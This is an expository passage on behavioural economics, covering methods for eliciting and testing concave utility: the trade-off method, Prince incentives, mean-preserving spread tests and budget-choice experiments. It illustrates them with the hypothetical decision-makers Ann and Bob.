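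### Strategic answers and the sealed envelope

Wakker and Deneffe could rely on imaginary payoffs, but economists usually want to give people a reason to answer truthfully. The standard solution, paying for one randomly drawn question, doesn't work well when each answer determines the next question. Suppose a risk-neutral person faces a coin flip with gauge amounts of $1 and $6 and a starting amount of $6. Their true first answer is $11, so the second question would offer them $11 on heads and $6 on tails, worth $8.50 on average. If they answer $26 instead, the second question offers them $26 on heads and $6 on tails, worth $16 on average. Exaggerating the first answer lowers their expected payoff if the experimenter pays out the first question, but raises what they can get from the later ones.

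Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021), in *Prince*, credit Glenn Harrison with pointing out the problem in 1986. Some experimenters get around it by letting a computer choose each question in a way that is too complicated to exploit. But then people have to trust the experimenter that answering honestly is in their interest. In the trade-off method, people can hardly miss that their answers affect later questions, since they copy their own answer into the next one.

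The Prince system works as follows:

1. Before the first question, each person draws a sealed envelope. It contains a slip of paper that describes one complete choice between two lotteries.
2. The experimenter asks for instructions about what to choose from the envelope, instead of asking what the person would do in an imaginary case. If someone says that x₁ is €40, for example, and their envelope offers €50 in its place, they want the lottery with the €50.
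3. At the end, the experimenter opens the envelope, follows the instructions and plays out the chosen lottery.

Participants can no longer improve their options by exaggerating, because the paper in the envelope does not change. An untruthful answer can only lead the experimenter to choose the wrong lottery. The name Prince stands for the system's features: the real choice exists PRior to the experiment, participants give INstructions, the choice is Concrete, and the envelope contains the Entire choice. The last feature distinguishes the system from the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which only the price is random and people may think they are bargaining over it.

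Nobody knows in advance which amounts will come up in chained questions, and this causes two further difficulties. First, a person's answers may not determine the choice in the envelope, so they have to choose on the spot. Second, a person who learns that certain amounts can't be in the envelope has no reason to think carefully about questions that contain them. Johnson and colleagues therefore used earlier theories and pilot studies to decide what to put in the envelopes, and told people that an outcome of more than €3,000 was possible.

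The experimenters tried the system with 80 economics students in Rotterdam. Each student completed a practice sequence and then three standard sequences of four steps, with different starting and gauge amounts. The experimenters paid every student €5 for coming, but opened envelopes for only nine of them, chosen at random. This let them afford large prizes, which mattered because utility is hard to distinguish from a straight line when prizes are small. The students' answers determined the choice in eight of the nine envelopes, and the ninth student chose on the spot.

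In a separate experiment with 51 students, Johnson and colleagues compared Prince with the usual random draw at the end. Their benchmark was a group of people who had each made only one choice, for real money. For all five pairs of lotteries, the share of safe choices was closer to the benchmark under Prince than under the random draw. However, the questions were not chained, and the benchmark came from another laboratory. No experiment in the paper compares Prince with another way of paying for chained questions.

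### Counting concave and convex people

A four-step sequence gives three comparisons between neighboring steps. Johnson and colleagues called a student's utility concave for that sequence if the step grew more often than it shrank, and convex if it shrank more often. They classified the remaining cases as linear or irregular.

| Sequence | Concave | Convex | Linear or irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
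| First | 37 | 13 | 30 |
| Second | 29 | 12 | 39 |
| Third | 21 | 14 | 45 |

More students had concave than convex utility in all three sequences, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first two (p = 0.31 in the third). In each sequence, about 20% of the students had exactly equal steps.

Concavity requires that no step be smaller than the one before, but people make mistakes, so the test uses a majority rule instead. Someone with linear utility who makes small random errors will have four slightly different steps. Only one of the 24 possible orders of those steps is always growing, so a strict test would almost never classify this person's utility as concave. The majority rule would classify it as concave half the time and convex the other half. The 37 concave students therefore mean little on their own. The evidence for concavity is that there were nearly three times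 as many of them as convex students.

Under the majority rule, 17 of the 36 people in Wakker and Deneffe's money experiment would have concave utility, seven convex, seven linear and five irregular. Nine of the 17 had at least one step that shrank. Only 15 of the 36 pass a strict test of concavity, which allows no step to shrink, and seven of those 15 have linear utility.

The rule would classify Ann as concave on her first sequence, where the steps grow once and never shrink. If the experimenter started at $6 with the finer gauge, her steps would be $5, $5, $12.50 and $10. They would grow once and shrink once, so the rule would classify her as irregular.

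Johnson and colleagues also fitted formulas to the sequences, and their median estimate of relative risk aversion was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. For a coin flip between $1 and $38.50, a person with that parameter and no probability weighting would have a risk premium of about 46 cents, compared with Bob's $2.98. Johnson and colleagues conclude that at moderate stakes, most risk aversion comes from factors other than utility. This is consistent with the estimates of Tversky and Kahneman and of Drichoutis and Lusk.

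Equal steps may not always reflect a preference because, as Wakker and Deneffe warned, adding the same number each time is an easy way to get through the questions. In their two experiments, 16 people gave equally spaced answers. But people can also take a shortcut in certainty-equivalent questions by calculating the expected value, and 20 people did.

Another 54 students answered the same questions as Johnson and colleagues' main group, but without real payoffs. Their answers were noisier and contained more extreme values, but the general pattern was similar.

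### How errors build up

In the trade-off method, a mistake in one answer shifts every later amount. Wakker and Deneffe estimated that if errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth amount will be three times the error in the first, and they called this a disadvantage of the method.

In *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Blavatskyy (2006) worked out how response errors affect the elicited utilities, assuming that each answer adds an independent error to the value of a lottery. When the utilities of the two ends are set to 0 and 1, the variance of the i-th utility in a sequence of n steps is proportional to i(1 − i/n). With four steps, the utility of the middle amount has a third more variance than the utilities of its neighbors. Blavatskyy contrasts this with Wakker and Deneffe's conjecture that errors grow along the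 sequence, but the two claims are compatible because the conjecture is about the amounts, while his result is about utilities after both ends are fixed.

The concavity test compares steps, so accumulated errors matter less than they might seem to. If a risk-neutral person answers $12 instead of $11 to the first question above and answers the others perfectly, the steps are $6, $5, $5 and $5. Each later question starts from the wrong amount but still adds the right amount of utility. In bisection, a one-dollar mistake in the first answer changed all four steps. But one mistake is still enough to make this person fail a strict test, and they would count as convex even under the majority rule, since the steps shrink once and never grow.

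Blavatskyy's variance also depends on the weight the person gives the event. Doubling that weight cuts the variance to a quarter, so using an event that people consider likely gives more precise utilities, if the errors stay the same size.

He looked for the most efficient way to measure utility. One alternative, which Mohammed Abdellaoui and others had proposed in 2004, uses a short standard sequence to find the probability that a person weights as one half, and then uses bisection with that probability. For Bob, that probability would be about 65%. If all types of question produce equally large errors, this procedure is the most efficient for 11 or more amounts when the weight in the trade-off questions is at most one third. The threshold rises to 19 amounts for a weight of up to one half and to 64 for a weight of up to two thirds. Experimenters had used the trade-off method to find only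 four to six amounts, so his result supports their practice.

The thresholds fall if trade-off questions are harder to answer than the others, and they probably are. A person has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure amount, and Wakker and Deneffe found that people had more trouble with trade-off questions at first. They expected the difficulty to ease with practice, because the gauge amounts never change. The method also takes one more question than certainty equivalents to find the same number of utilities.

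Other researchers have used simulations to study how errors spread:

- Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, used a standard sequence to calculate probability weights. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of two kinds of mistake, with a typical error of 5% in each answer. The resulting errors in the average weights were always below 5% and mostly below 3%. These are averages over a whole group, in which individual errors partly cancel, so the result says little about whether the method can classify one person correctly.
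- *Measuring covariation between preference parameters* reports a large simulation of whether people with more concave utility also weight probabilities more cautiously. The simulated experimenters measured both with a procedure that starts from the trade-off method, and the estimated relationship was strongly and systematically distorted. In such procedures, the experimenter calculates the weights from the utilities, so a mistake in one affects the other.
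- Richard and Baudin (2020) show in *Asymmetric noise and systematic biases* that if answers are more likely to err in one direction than the other, the trade-off method can give systematically biased utilities. Such an asymmetry seems plausible, because no sensible answer is lower than the amount in the previous question, but there is no upper limit.

Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking for errors by measuring the same sequence again with different gauge amounts. The experimenter keeps x₀ and x₁, finds two new gauge amounts that make the person indifferent in the first comparison, and checks whether these amounts also lead from x₁ to x₂ and from x₂ to x₃. If they don't, the person has made a mistake or doesn't follow the model. An adviser helping someone with a decision can point out the inconsistency and ask them to think again.

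### Later uses

Bleichrodt and Pinto used the method in personal interviews with 51 economics students in Barcelona, who imagined diseases and treatments much like those in Wakker and Deneffe's life experiment. The gauge amounts were 45 and 55 years and the starting amount was zero, so here the gauge amounts lay above the sequence. The students first looked for amounts at which one treatment was clearly better, then narrowed the range until the choice was difficult. Of the 49 students analyzed, 29 had steps that grew in at least three of the five comparisons, 13 had equal steps in at least three, and only one had steps that shrank in at least three.

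Abdellaoui had independently extended the method to probability weights for money in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (2000). After finding a standard sequence with n steps, the experimenter asks what chance of the top amount, with the bottom amount otherwise, would be as good as getting the j-th amount for certain. The weight of that probability is j/n. For the middle amount of a four-step sequence, Ann would answer 50% and Bob about 65%. From these answers, the experimenter can tell that Bob weights probabilities and Ann does not, which the standard sequence alone could not reveal.

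In *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion* (2013), Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended standard sequences to run from losses through zero to gains. They asked 75 economics students in Rotterdam to imagine betting on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn contained five red and five black balls, and the other contained ten balls in unknown proportions. The students narrowed down each answer through a series of choices and then set the exact amount with a slider.

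For gains from the known urn, 45 of the 72 students in the analysis had concave utility, 24 convex and three linear. Results for the unknown urn were similar, as expected if the method separates utility from beliefs about the event. The counts are based on the area under the whole utility curve, which is more than half the total area when the curve bulges upward overall. Ann's area is about 0.59, so she would count as concave.

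Abdellaoui and colleagues also ran the kind of check that Wakker and Deneffe had suggested, measuring the second and third gains in the sequence again with a different gauge amount. The two measurements did not differ significantly for the unknown urn. For the known urn, the difference was marginal for the second gain (p = 0.055) and insignificant for the third. Individual answers varied more, with rank correlations between the two measurements of 0.52 to 0.69. When students faced a choice again, they made the same decision 64% of the time, but the experimenters had deliberately repeated choices in which the two options were nearly equally good.

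The largest application Johnson and colleagues mention is by Stephen Dimmock and others, who used the method in 2018 with several thousand members of the American Life Panel, a representative survey sample. Like the other studies before Prince, theirs did not rule out strategic answers.

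## Choosing between a lottery and its mean-preserving spreads

In Goeree and García-Pola's test, people only choose between two lotteries, whereas the trade-off method requires them to name amounts of money. No question depends on an earlier answer, so a mistake doesn't carry over into later questions as it does in the trade-off method. Neither option is a sure amount, so a special liking for certainty can't affect the result. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that anyone with concave utility prefers a lottery to every mean-preserving spread of it. Goeree and García-Pola pick a few spreads such that, conversely, a person who rejects all of them must have concave utility over the prizes.

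### Emptying the middle prizes

A lottery pays $1, $16, $21 or $38.50 with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. One mean-preserving spread moves all the probability on $16 to the neighboring prizes. A quarter of it must go to $1 and three quarters to $21, because 0.25 × $1 + 0.75 × $21 = $16. Another spread moves all the probability on $21, seven ninths of it to $16 and two ninths to $38.50. These are the $16 spread and the $21 spread, named after the prize each one removes. Neither $1 nor $38.50 can be removed this way, because no prize lies below $1 or above $38.50 to balance the move.

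As before, set the utility of $1 to 0 and of $38.50 to 1, and write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities of $16 and $21. Under expected utility, the original lottery is better than the $16 spread by

p₂ × (u₁ − ¾u₂)

and better than the $21 spread by

p₃ × (u₂ − (7/9)u₁ − 2/9)

A person who picks the original over the $16 spread therefore has u₁ ≥ ¾u₂, and a person who picks it over the $21 spread has u₂ ≥ (7/9)u₁ + 2/9. These are the same two inequalities that define concave utility in the triangle of possible utilities, so a person's two choices place them in one of the triangle's four regions.

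Ann's utility satisfies the first inequality but not the second, so she prefers the original lottery to the $16 spread but prefers the $21 spread to the original. Her two choices show that her utility is flattest between $16 and $21, which the price list could not show.

Neither p₂ nor p₃ affects which lottery is better, so someone who follows expected utility must make the same pair of choices whatever the probabilities in the original lottery. An experimenter can therefore test expected utility as well as concavity by repeating the two questions with different probabilities.

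### The theorem for any number of prizes

Suppose a lottery has K prizes, x₁ < … < x_K, and every prize between the lowest and highest has a positive probability. For each of these K − 2 middle prizes, there is a spread that moves all its probability to the two adjacent prizes while keeping the mean the same. Goeree and García-Pola prove that a person who follows expected utility has a concave utility function over the K prizes if and only if they like the original lottery at least as much as each spread.

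The proof starts with the spread that moves all the probability on x_k to its two neighbors. Since that probability is positive, the person likes the original lottery at least as much as this spread exactly when the three-amount inequality holds for x_k and its neighbors, which means that utility is at least as steep just below x_k as just above it. If the person likes the original at least as much as every spread, the slope of utility never rises from one step to the next.

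If the slopes between neighboring prizes never increase as the prizes get larger, concavity also holds for prizes that are not neighbors. For any three prizes x < y < z on the list, the slopes from x to y and from y to z are weighted averages of the slopes of the steps they span. Every step below y is at least as steep as every step above it, so the first average is at least as large as the second. Conversely, a concave function satisfies this inequality for every three prizes, including neighbors.

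Ten prizes contain 120 different sets of three, but the theorem shows that eight choices cover them all. The result still applies only to the prizes in the lottery. If the four prizes were $1, $11, $26 and $38.50, the slopes of Ann's utility would be 0.04, 0.023 and 0.02, and she would choose the original both times. Adding prizes would make the test less likely to miss a risk-seeking stretch like hers, but prizes that are closer together also make the original and its spread harder to tell apart.

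### The experiment with 72 people

The 72 people who had filled in the price list then saw six screens, each with a different original lottery and its two spreads. On each screen, they chose between the original and the $16 spread and between the original and the $21 spread, making twelve choices in all. The sessions took place over Zoom. The screens showed the probabilities as numbers and as bars, and the software shuffled their positions for each person. Everyone was paid the outcome of one randomly drawn choice from each part of the experiment. Average earnings were about 49 Australian dollars, including a participation fee.

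The next table gives the chances, in percent, of $1, $16, $21 and $38.50, in that order.

| Set | Original | $16 spread | $21 spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21, 16, 63, 0 | 25, 0, 75, 0 | 21, 65, 0, 14 |
| 2 | 27, 64, 9, 0 | 43, 0, 57, 0 | 27, 71, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 57, 16, 27, 0 | 61, 0, 39, 0 | 57, 37, 0, 6 |
| 4 | 0, 16, 63, 21 | 4, 0, 75, 21 | 0, 65, 0, 35 |
| 5 | 0, 64, 27, 9 | 16, 0, 75, 9 | 0, 85, 0, 15 |
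| 6 | 0, 16, 27, 57 | 4, 0, 39, 57 | 0, 37, 0, 63 |

Ann's pattern was the most common among the 432 pairs of choices. If most people were risk averse in the economist's sense, most pairs would have been the original lottery both times.

| Against the $16 spread | Against the $21 spread | Utility, under expected utility | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Concave | 29.6% |
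| Original | Spread | Flattest between $16 and $21 | 36.3% |
| Spread | Original | Steepest between $16 and $21 | 19.2% |
| Spread | Spread | Convex | 14.8% |

People did not choose at random, which would have put about 25% in each row (p < 0.0001). They preferred the original to the $16 spread in 66% of choices, but to the $21 spread in only 49%. The $16 spread raises the chance of getting $1, while the $21 spread raises the chance of getting $38.50.

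Expected utility did no better than concavity. Only two of the 72 people made the same pair of choices in all six sets, and only one of them always chose the original. Thirty-one made the same pair in more than half of the sets. The distribution of answers also differed from set to set (p = 0.0004). Goeree and García-Pola conclude that neither expected utility nor concavity has much support.

### How much could be noise

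A wrong choice in this experiment costs very little. For someone with square-root utility, which is concave, the original lottery in set 1 has a certainty equivalent of $13.97 and the $21 spread has one of $13.53, so picking the spread costs them 43 cents. Over all twelve choices, this loss ranges from 5 cents to $1.71, with a median of about 40 cents. The experimenters paid for only one of the twelve, so a typical mistake costs about 3 cents on average. People who see little difference between two lotteries may not think hard about them.

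If everyone followed expected utility, but each choice matched their true preference only 75% of the time, we would expect about two people out of 72 to make the same pair of choices in all six sets, about 13 to do so in at least five, and about 36 in at least four. The actual numbers were two, 16 and 31. A 25% error rate seems plausible, because it means that a person who faces the same choice twice decides the same way 62.5% of the time, and Abdellaoui and colleagues found 64% for repeated choices between bets that were nearly equally good. So the finding that only two people were consistent is not good evidence against expected utility.

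Random mistakes do much less to reconcile the data with concave utility. If all 72 people had concave utility and made mistakes a quarter of the time, they would choose the original twice in about 56% of pairs, not 30%. With this error rate, the shares in the table imply that about 29% of people have concave utility, 53% have preferences like Ann's, 19% have utility that is steepest in the middle, and almost nobody has convex utility. Mistakes spread the answers over all four patterns, but allowing for them hardly changes the estimated share of people with concave utility.

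This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every choice, which is doubtful. People probably make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal in value to them. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) points out that for some mean-preserving spreads, the more risk-averse of two people is closer to indifference. In Set 1, for example, a person with CRRA utility and a ρ of 5 loses less than a thousandth of a cent by taking the $21 spread, despite being far more risk averse than a person with square-root utility. Both lotteries carry a 21% chance of $1, and the person with a ρ of 5 cares so much about that chance that the other prizes hardly matter.

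So in sets 1 to 3, a very risk-averse person might choose the $21 spread about half the time and so look like Ann. This doesn't happen in the other sets, where neither the original nor the $21 spread can pay $1. In set 4, for example, the same person would lose about $2.65 by taking the $21 spread. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) studies choices between lotteries and their spreads by people who follow expected utility with noise, including cases where the noise changes the expected order of two people.

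Error rates that vary between sets could also explain part of the difference in answers across the six sets. If the error rate is constant, that difference is the experiment's strongest evidence against expected utility, because stable preferences should then produce about the same distribution of answers in each set.

### Bob in the six sets

The two inequalities describe utility only for people who follow expected utility. For Bob, whose utility is a straight line, every preference between a lottery and its spread comes from probability weighting. His value for a lottery over the four prizes is

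1 + 15w(a) + 5w(b) + 17.5w(c)

where a is the chance of at least $16, b the chance of at least $21 and c the chance of $38.50. Emptying $21 replaces both b and c with their weighted average, (2/9)b + (7/9)c. Bob therefore prefers the original to the $21 spread when

(2/9)w(b) + (7/9)w(c) ≥ w((2/9)b + (7/9)c)

This inequality concerns the shape of w, not of u. A similar one holds for the $16 spread, with ¾a + ¼b as the average. Bob's weighting curve is concave at small probabilities and convex at large ones, so his choices depend on which part of the probability scale the experimenter uses.

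| Set | Original | $16 spread | $21 spread | Spreads that Bob prefers to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.44 | $12.37 | $14.92 | $21 spread |
| 2 | $10.19 | $10.15 | $11.13 | $21 spread |
| 3 | $8.29 | $8.30 | $10.03 | Both |
| 4 | $23.89 | $21.97 | $23.75 | Neither |
| 5 | $20.84 | $16.97 | $21.11 | $21 spread |
| 6 | $27.22 | $25.31 | $27.05 | Neither |

In set 1, Bob makes the same choices as Ann, and his preferences are strong. The $21 spread offers him a 14% chance of $38.50, which he treats as a 22% chance. An experimenter who used only that set would wrongly conclude that his utility is not concave, when it is linear. All six sets together would show that something other than the shape of his utility affects his choices, because they change with the probabilities and Ann's never do.

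Bob chooses the original twice in two of the six sets and makes Ann's pair of choices in three. In the experiment, people chose the original twice 30% of the time and made Ann's pair of choices 36% of the time. But Bob never takes the $16 spread while rejecting the $21 spread, a pattern that 19% of the pairs followed. People like Bob could account for much of what Goeree and García-Pola saw, but explaining the rest would require some noise in their choices or other kinds of people.

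Other evidence suggests that people like small chances of large prizes for reasons other than the shape of their utility. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022) found in *Skewness Seeking* that students and executives in a laboratory experiment both made riskier choices when the lotteries had positive skew, meaning a small chance of an unusually large prize. The researchers compared convex utility with two forms of probability weighting as explanations and found no role for convex utility. In sets 1 to 3, the $21 spread adds such a prize, since the original cannot pay $38.50.

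How to interpret the 30% depends on what risk aversion means. If it means never preferring a spread (strong risk aversion), most of the choices contradict it, whether utility or weighting causes them. If it means concave utility, the experiment is much less conclusive, because inferring the utility function from the choices requires expected utility, which Goeree and García-Pola reject in the same paper.

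### A larger trial

In January 2025, Goeree and García-Pola registered a plan for a larger trial that deals with several of these problems. The 350 to 400 subjects would come from the laboratory at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain. They could say "I don't care" and let the software choose for them, so people with linear utility would no longer have to pick at random. Some choices would have an obviously better option. Others would appear twice, which would give a direct estimate of the error rate that had to be assumed in the earlier calculation.

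In their analysis plan, Goeree and García-Pola call their 72-person experiment a pilot. They intended to analyze the data both with and without people whose choices seemed particularly noisy. In their simulations, 230 people were enough to show with 99% confidence that the low share of risk-averse choices was not due to chance, even if half chose at random. If the price list and the spreads again gave different results, they planned to check which better matched answers to survey questions about risk.

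The plan also keeps every probability between 10% and 90% to prevent distortions. This restriction would not address Bob's case, because his gain from the $21 spread is largest in Set 1, which already satisfies it.

Goeree and García-Pola planned to collect the data in January 2025 and to write the paper between May and August. In April 2026, the registry still listed the trial as in development, with no data or paper attached, and no results appear to have been published.

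### Earlier choices between stocks

Researchers offered people a choice between a lottery and a riskier one with the same mean before Goeree and García-Pola's test. In *Testing for risk aversion* (2001), Moshe Levy and Haim Levy asked 132 students and 62 practitioners to imagine investing $10,000 in one of two stocks. One stock had an even chance of gaining nothing or $1,500. The other was equally likely to lose $500 or to gain $500, $1,000 or $2,000. Both have an average gain of $750, and the second is a spread of the first, with $0 split into −$500 and $500, and $1,500 split into $1,000 and $2,000. Levy and Levy reported that "most individuals are not risk-averse".

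They described the result more cautiously in *Arrow-Pratt risk aversion, risk premium and decision weights* (2002), which used the same pair of stocks. There, a large proportion of choices contradicted risk aversion, possibly because of non-concave utility or probability weighting. The usual probability weighting does not explain the choice of the spread well for this pair. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, which include strong loss aversion, the safer stock is worth about $560 and the spread about $340. Someone who chose the spread was therefore departing from typical prospect theory as well as from concave utility.

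Levy and Levy (2002), in *Prospect theory*, used a similar method to test the theory's S-shaped value function, which is concave for gains and convex for losses. In one pair, the first stock had an even chance of losing $3,000 or gaining $4,500, and the second had a 25% chance of losing $6,000 and a 75% chance of gaining $3,000. Both average a $750 gain. If people weight outcomes by their true probabilities, anyone with an S-shaped value function prefers the second stock, but 71% chose the first. From this and other pairs, Levy and Levy concluded that at least 62% to 76% of their subjects did not have an S-shaped value function.

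Peter Wakker disagreed in a 2003 comment, *The Data of Levy and Levy (2002)*, where he calculated what prospect theory predicts when it includes probability weighting. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the theory correctly predicts the majority choice in all three pairs that Levy and Levy had used to test it. They had left out weighting because all their probabilities were at least 25%, and because in one pair all the outcomes were equally likely.

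However, equal probabilities don't guarantee equal weights. Bob would give four equally likely prizes weights of 0.29, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.43, from best to worst. In Levy and Levy's pair with equally likely outcomes, Wakker found that the best and worst outcomes had about twice the weight of the ones in between.

Levy and Levy (2003) replied in *Risk-Aversion, Risk-Seeking, and Subjective Probability Weighting* that Wakker's note was "technically correct", but they did not give up their conclusion. They maintained that people do not distort equal probabilities when the amounts are moderate, and cited other economists in support. Wakker had already objected that one of these, Quiggin, allowed equally likely outcomes to have different weights. Levy and Levy's stronger argument came from a separate experiment, in which 50% of subjects chose a lottery that was worse for anyone with an S-shaped value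 function, even after allowing for Tversky and Kahneman's weights. But this shows only that the S-shaped value function and those weights did not jointly describe these subjects, not which of the two was wrong for them.

In *Stochastic Dominance and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Baucells Alibés and Heukamp (2007) worked out conditions under which one lottery is better than another for everyone with a given shape of value function and a given shape of weighting function. Using these conditions in an experiment, they could reject the reverse shape that Levy and Levy had advocated, convex for gains and concave for losses, as long as people's weighting functions were of the kind that other studies had found.

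These stock experiments also provide less evidence than four independent studies would. Wakker (2003), in *Note to Compare Four Papers by Haim Levy and Moshe Levy*, found that almost all of the data appeared in at least two of the four papers. The 2001 pair with the average of $750 appeared in three, one of which added 66 professors to the sample. Most of the choices were hypothetical, although one pair was repeated with real money.

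### Spreads with even chances

A larger group of experiments uses only even chances, and these usually find that most people are risk averse. The design comes from the economists Louis Eeckhoudt and Harris Schlesinger. Suppose someone is due to receive $38.50 but faces deductions of $10 and $12.50, assigned by a coin toss. They can take one deduction on heads and the other on tails, which gives an even chance of $28.50 or $26. Or they can take both on the same side of the coin, which gives an even chance of $38.50 or $16. Both lotteries average $27.25, but the second is a spread of the first, so a risk-averse person keeps the deductions apart.

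Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011), in *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, gave a large representative sample and a group of students choices between a lottery and a mean-preserving spread of it. Most decisions were consistent with risk aversion. Deck and Schlesinger (2014), in *Consistency of Higher Order Risk Preferences*, also report that a majority seems to be risk averse, though a significant minority is not. They explain the difference by a single trait. Risk-averse people like to combine good outcomes with bad ones, while the others like to combine good with good and bad with bad.

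Haering, Heinrich and Mayrhofer found the same division in China, the United States and Germany in *Exploring the Consistency of Higher-Order Risk Preferences*. Deck and Schlesinger (2018) review earlier studies in *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* and describe risk aversion as the most common laboratory finding.

People like Bob could produce both these results and the 30% that Goeree and García-Pola found, though the two seem to conflict. Bob's premium on an even chance grows with the gap between the prizes, so when two even-chance lotteries have the same average, he always prefers the one with the smaller gap and would look risk averse. For example, he values the lottery with separate deductions at $27.05 and the other one at $25.46. But in Goeree and García-Pola's sets, where the chance of the top prize is sometimes small, he rejects both spreads only a third of the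 time.

Ann's choice also depends on the amounts. In the example, she prefers to have both deductions together, just as she prefers an even chance of $38.50 or $16 to its expected value in cash. If she were due $21, with deductions of $5 and $15, she would keep them apart. An experiment that used only amounts like the second set would classify her as risk averse.

### Prize-or-nothing lotteries

Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, thought the earlier evidence against risk aversion was unreliable because the questions were hypothetical, the experimenters did not check whether each person was risk averse in other choices, and some of the choices were probably mistakes. He ran an experiment in which 106 students each made 30 choices and were paid for one of them.

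In ten of these choices, the two lotteries had the same expected value and each paid a prize or nothing. One offered a $10 prize, with a chance that rose from 10% to 100% across the pairs, and the other offered a 50% chance of a prize that rose from $2 to $20. In the third pair, for example, students chose between a 30% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $6. The first is a spread of the second because it moves probability from $6 to $10 and to nothing. The fifth pair offered the same lottery twice.

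The other 20 choices were between a sure $5 and these same lotteries, and Bruner used them to identify the risk-averse students. Of the students who were risk averse on both lists, 76% chose the safer of the two lotteries at least seven times out of ten, as did 96% of the most risk averse. Only 24.5% of all the students chose the safer lottery every time, but about 71% did so at least seven times, compared with about 17% if they had chosen at random. Bruner concluded that risk-averse people do avoid spreads, and that when they choose one it is mostly by mistake.

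The lower prize is zero in all of Bruner's pairs, so the pairs test only whether average utility per dollar, counted from zero, falls as the prize grows. Ann's utility is not concave, but she would never strictly prefer the riskier lottery in a version of this test with $1 as the lower prize. Her utility per dollar above $1 falls from 0.04 at $16 to 0.033 at $21 and 0.027 at $38.50, and it never rises in between.

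Bob's choices fit the data poorly here, unlike in the even-chance experiments. He values a 30% chance of $10 at $3.18 and a 50% chance of $6 at $2.52, so he takes the riskier lottery. He does the same in eight of the nine pairs where the lotteries differ. The exception is the last pair, where the $10 is certain. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's slightly curved utility would change only one of those eight choices. Probability weighting with their median estimate can therefore reconcile the even-chance experiments with Goeree and García-Pola's results, but it predicts the opposite of what most of Bruner's students did.

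## Choices from budgets

In a budget experiment, people build their own lotteries instead of picking one of two ready-made ones, as they do in Goeree and García-Pola's test. Each person divides a budget between assets that pay in different states of the world, such as heads and tails, and the prices change from round to round. A choice shows that the person likes the chosen amounts at least as much as any others they could have afforded. The prices also give information about the slope of utility at the chosen amounts.

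### Fifty rounds with two assets

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, the computer drew a straight budget line at random, and each person clicked on a point on it to choose how many tokens they would get from account x and how many from account y. Only one account would pay. For 47 people the two accounts were equally likely to pay, and for the other 46 the chances were one third and two thirds. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 50 cents a token, about $19 on average.

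People's choices differed greatly. One person nearly always bought equal amounts of the two assets, as someone with extreme risk aversion would. Another spent about the same on each, as logarithmic utility implies. A third bought only the cheaper asset when the prices were far apart and equal amounts when they were close. Expected utility can explain either half of this third pattern, but not both. Bob would behave like the third person. With a fair coin he gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42, so he buys equal amounts unless one asset costs at least 1.38 times as much as the other.

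### The inequalities behind concave utility

Suppose a person buys x₁ dollars for state 1 and x₂ for state 2. The states have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and each dollar costs p₁ in one state and p₂ in the other. If the person follows expected utility and buys some of both, the last bit of the budget must add the same expected utility whichever asset it goes to. Otherwise they could gain by moving money across. For each state s, therefore,

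πₛu′(xₛ) = λpₛ, or u′(xₛ) = λpₛ/πₛ

where u′ is the slope of utility and λ is the value of a little more budget in that round. The experimenter knows the prices and probabilities but not λ, which can change from round to round.

If utility is concave and we sort the amounts a person chose in all rounds from smallest to largest, the slopes λp/π must never rise. Taking logarithms makes each comparison a linear inequality, with one unknown, ln λ, per round. Fifty rounds with two assets give 100 amounts and, if all are different, 99 inequalities between neighbors.

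Hal Varian published conditions of this kind in 1983. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) proves that they are also sufficient. If some values of λ satisfy every inequality, we can plot the slopes against the amounts and join the points with a line that never rises. The area under that line is a concave utility function that explains every choice.

Two rounds of choices can be enough to fail the test. In the next table, the coin is fair, the person pays in points, and each round's budget equals the cost of the chosen amounts.

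| Round | Cost of $1 on heads | Cost of $1 on tails | Choices that pass | Choices that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 2 points | $25 on heads, $15 on tails | $30 on heads, $10 on tails |
| 2 | 1 point | 3 points | $30 on heads, $10 on tails | $25 on heads, $15 on tails |

If the slope of utility at the heads amount is a in round 1 and b in round 2, the slope at the tails amount must be 2a in round 1 and 3b in round 2. For the choices that pass, the slopes at $10, $15, $25 and $30 are 3b, 2a, a and b. These never rise, as concavity requires, if b is between two thirds of a and a. For the choices that fail, the slopes from the smallest amount to the largest are 2a, 3b, b and a. Concavity would require b to be at most two thirds of a and also at least a, which is impossible.

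### The narrowest range of risk aversion

Demuynck and Hjertstrand also use these slopes to bound the Arrow-Pratt index without a formula for utility. The relative index is the rate at which the logarithm of the slope falls as the logarithm of the amount rises. Its average between two chosen amounts is therefore the fall in the log slope divided by the rise in the log amount. They look for the values of λ that keep the index within the narrowest range over all amounts. The constraints are linear, so linear programming can solve the problem quickly.

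For the choices that pass, the average index between $15 and $25 is ln 2 / ln(25/15), or 1.36, whatever a and b are. The averages from $10 to $15 and from $25 to $30 depend on b. Setting b to 0.88 times a makes both of them 0.69, and any other value of b makes one of them lower. The narrowest range is therefore 0.69 to 1.36. Demuynck and Hjertstrand prove that the narrowest range has zero width exactly when some CRRA function fits all the choices, so no CRRA function fits these. If the person had instead bought $30 and $15 in round 1, every average would be 1 and the range would have zero width. The same method with plain amounts in place of their logarithms bounds the absolute index, and a range of zero width then means that a CARA function fits.

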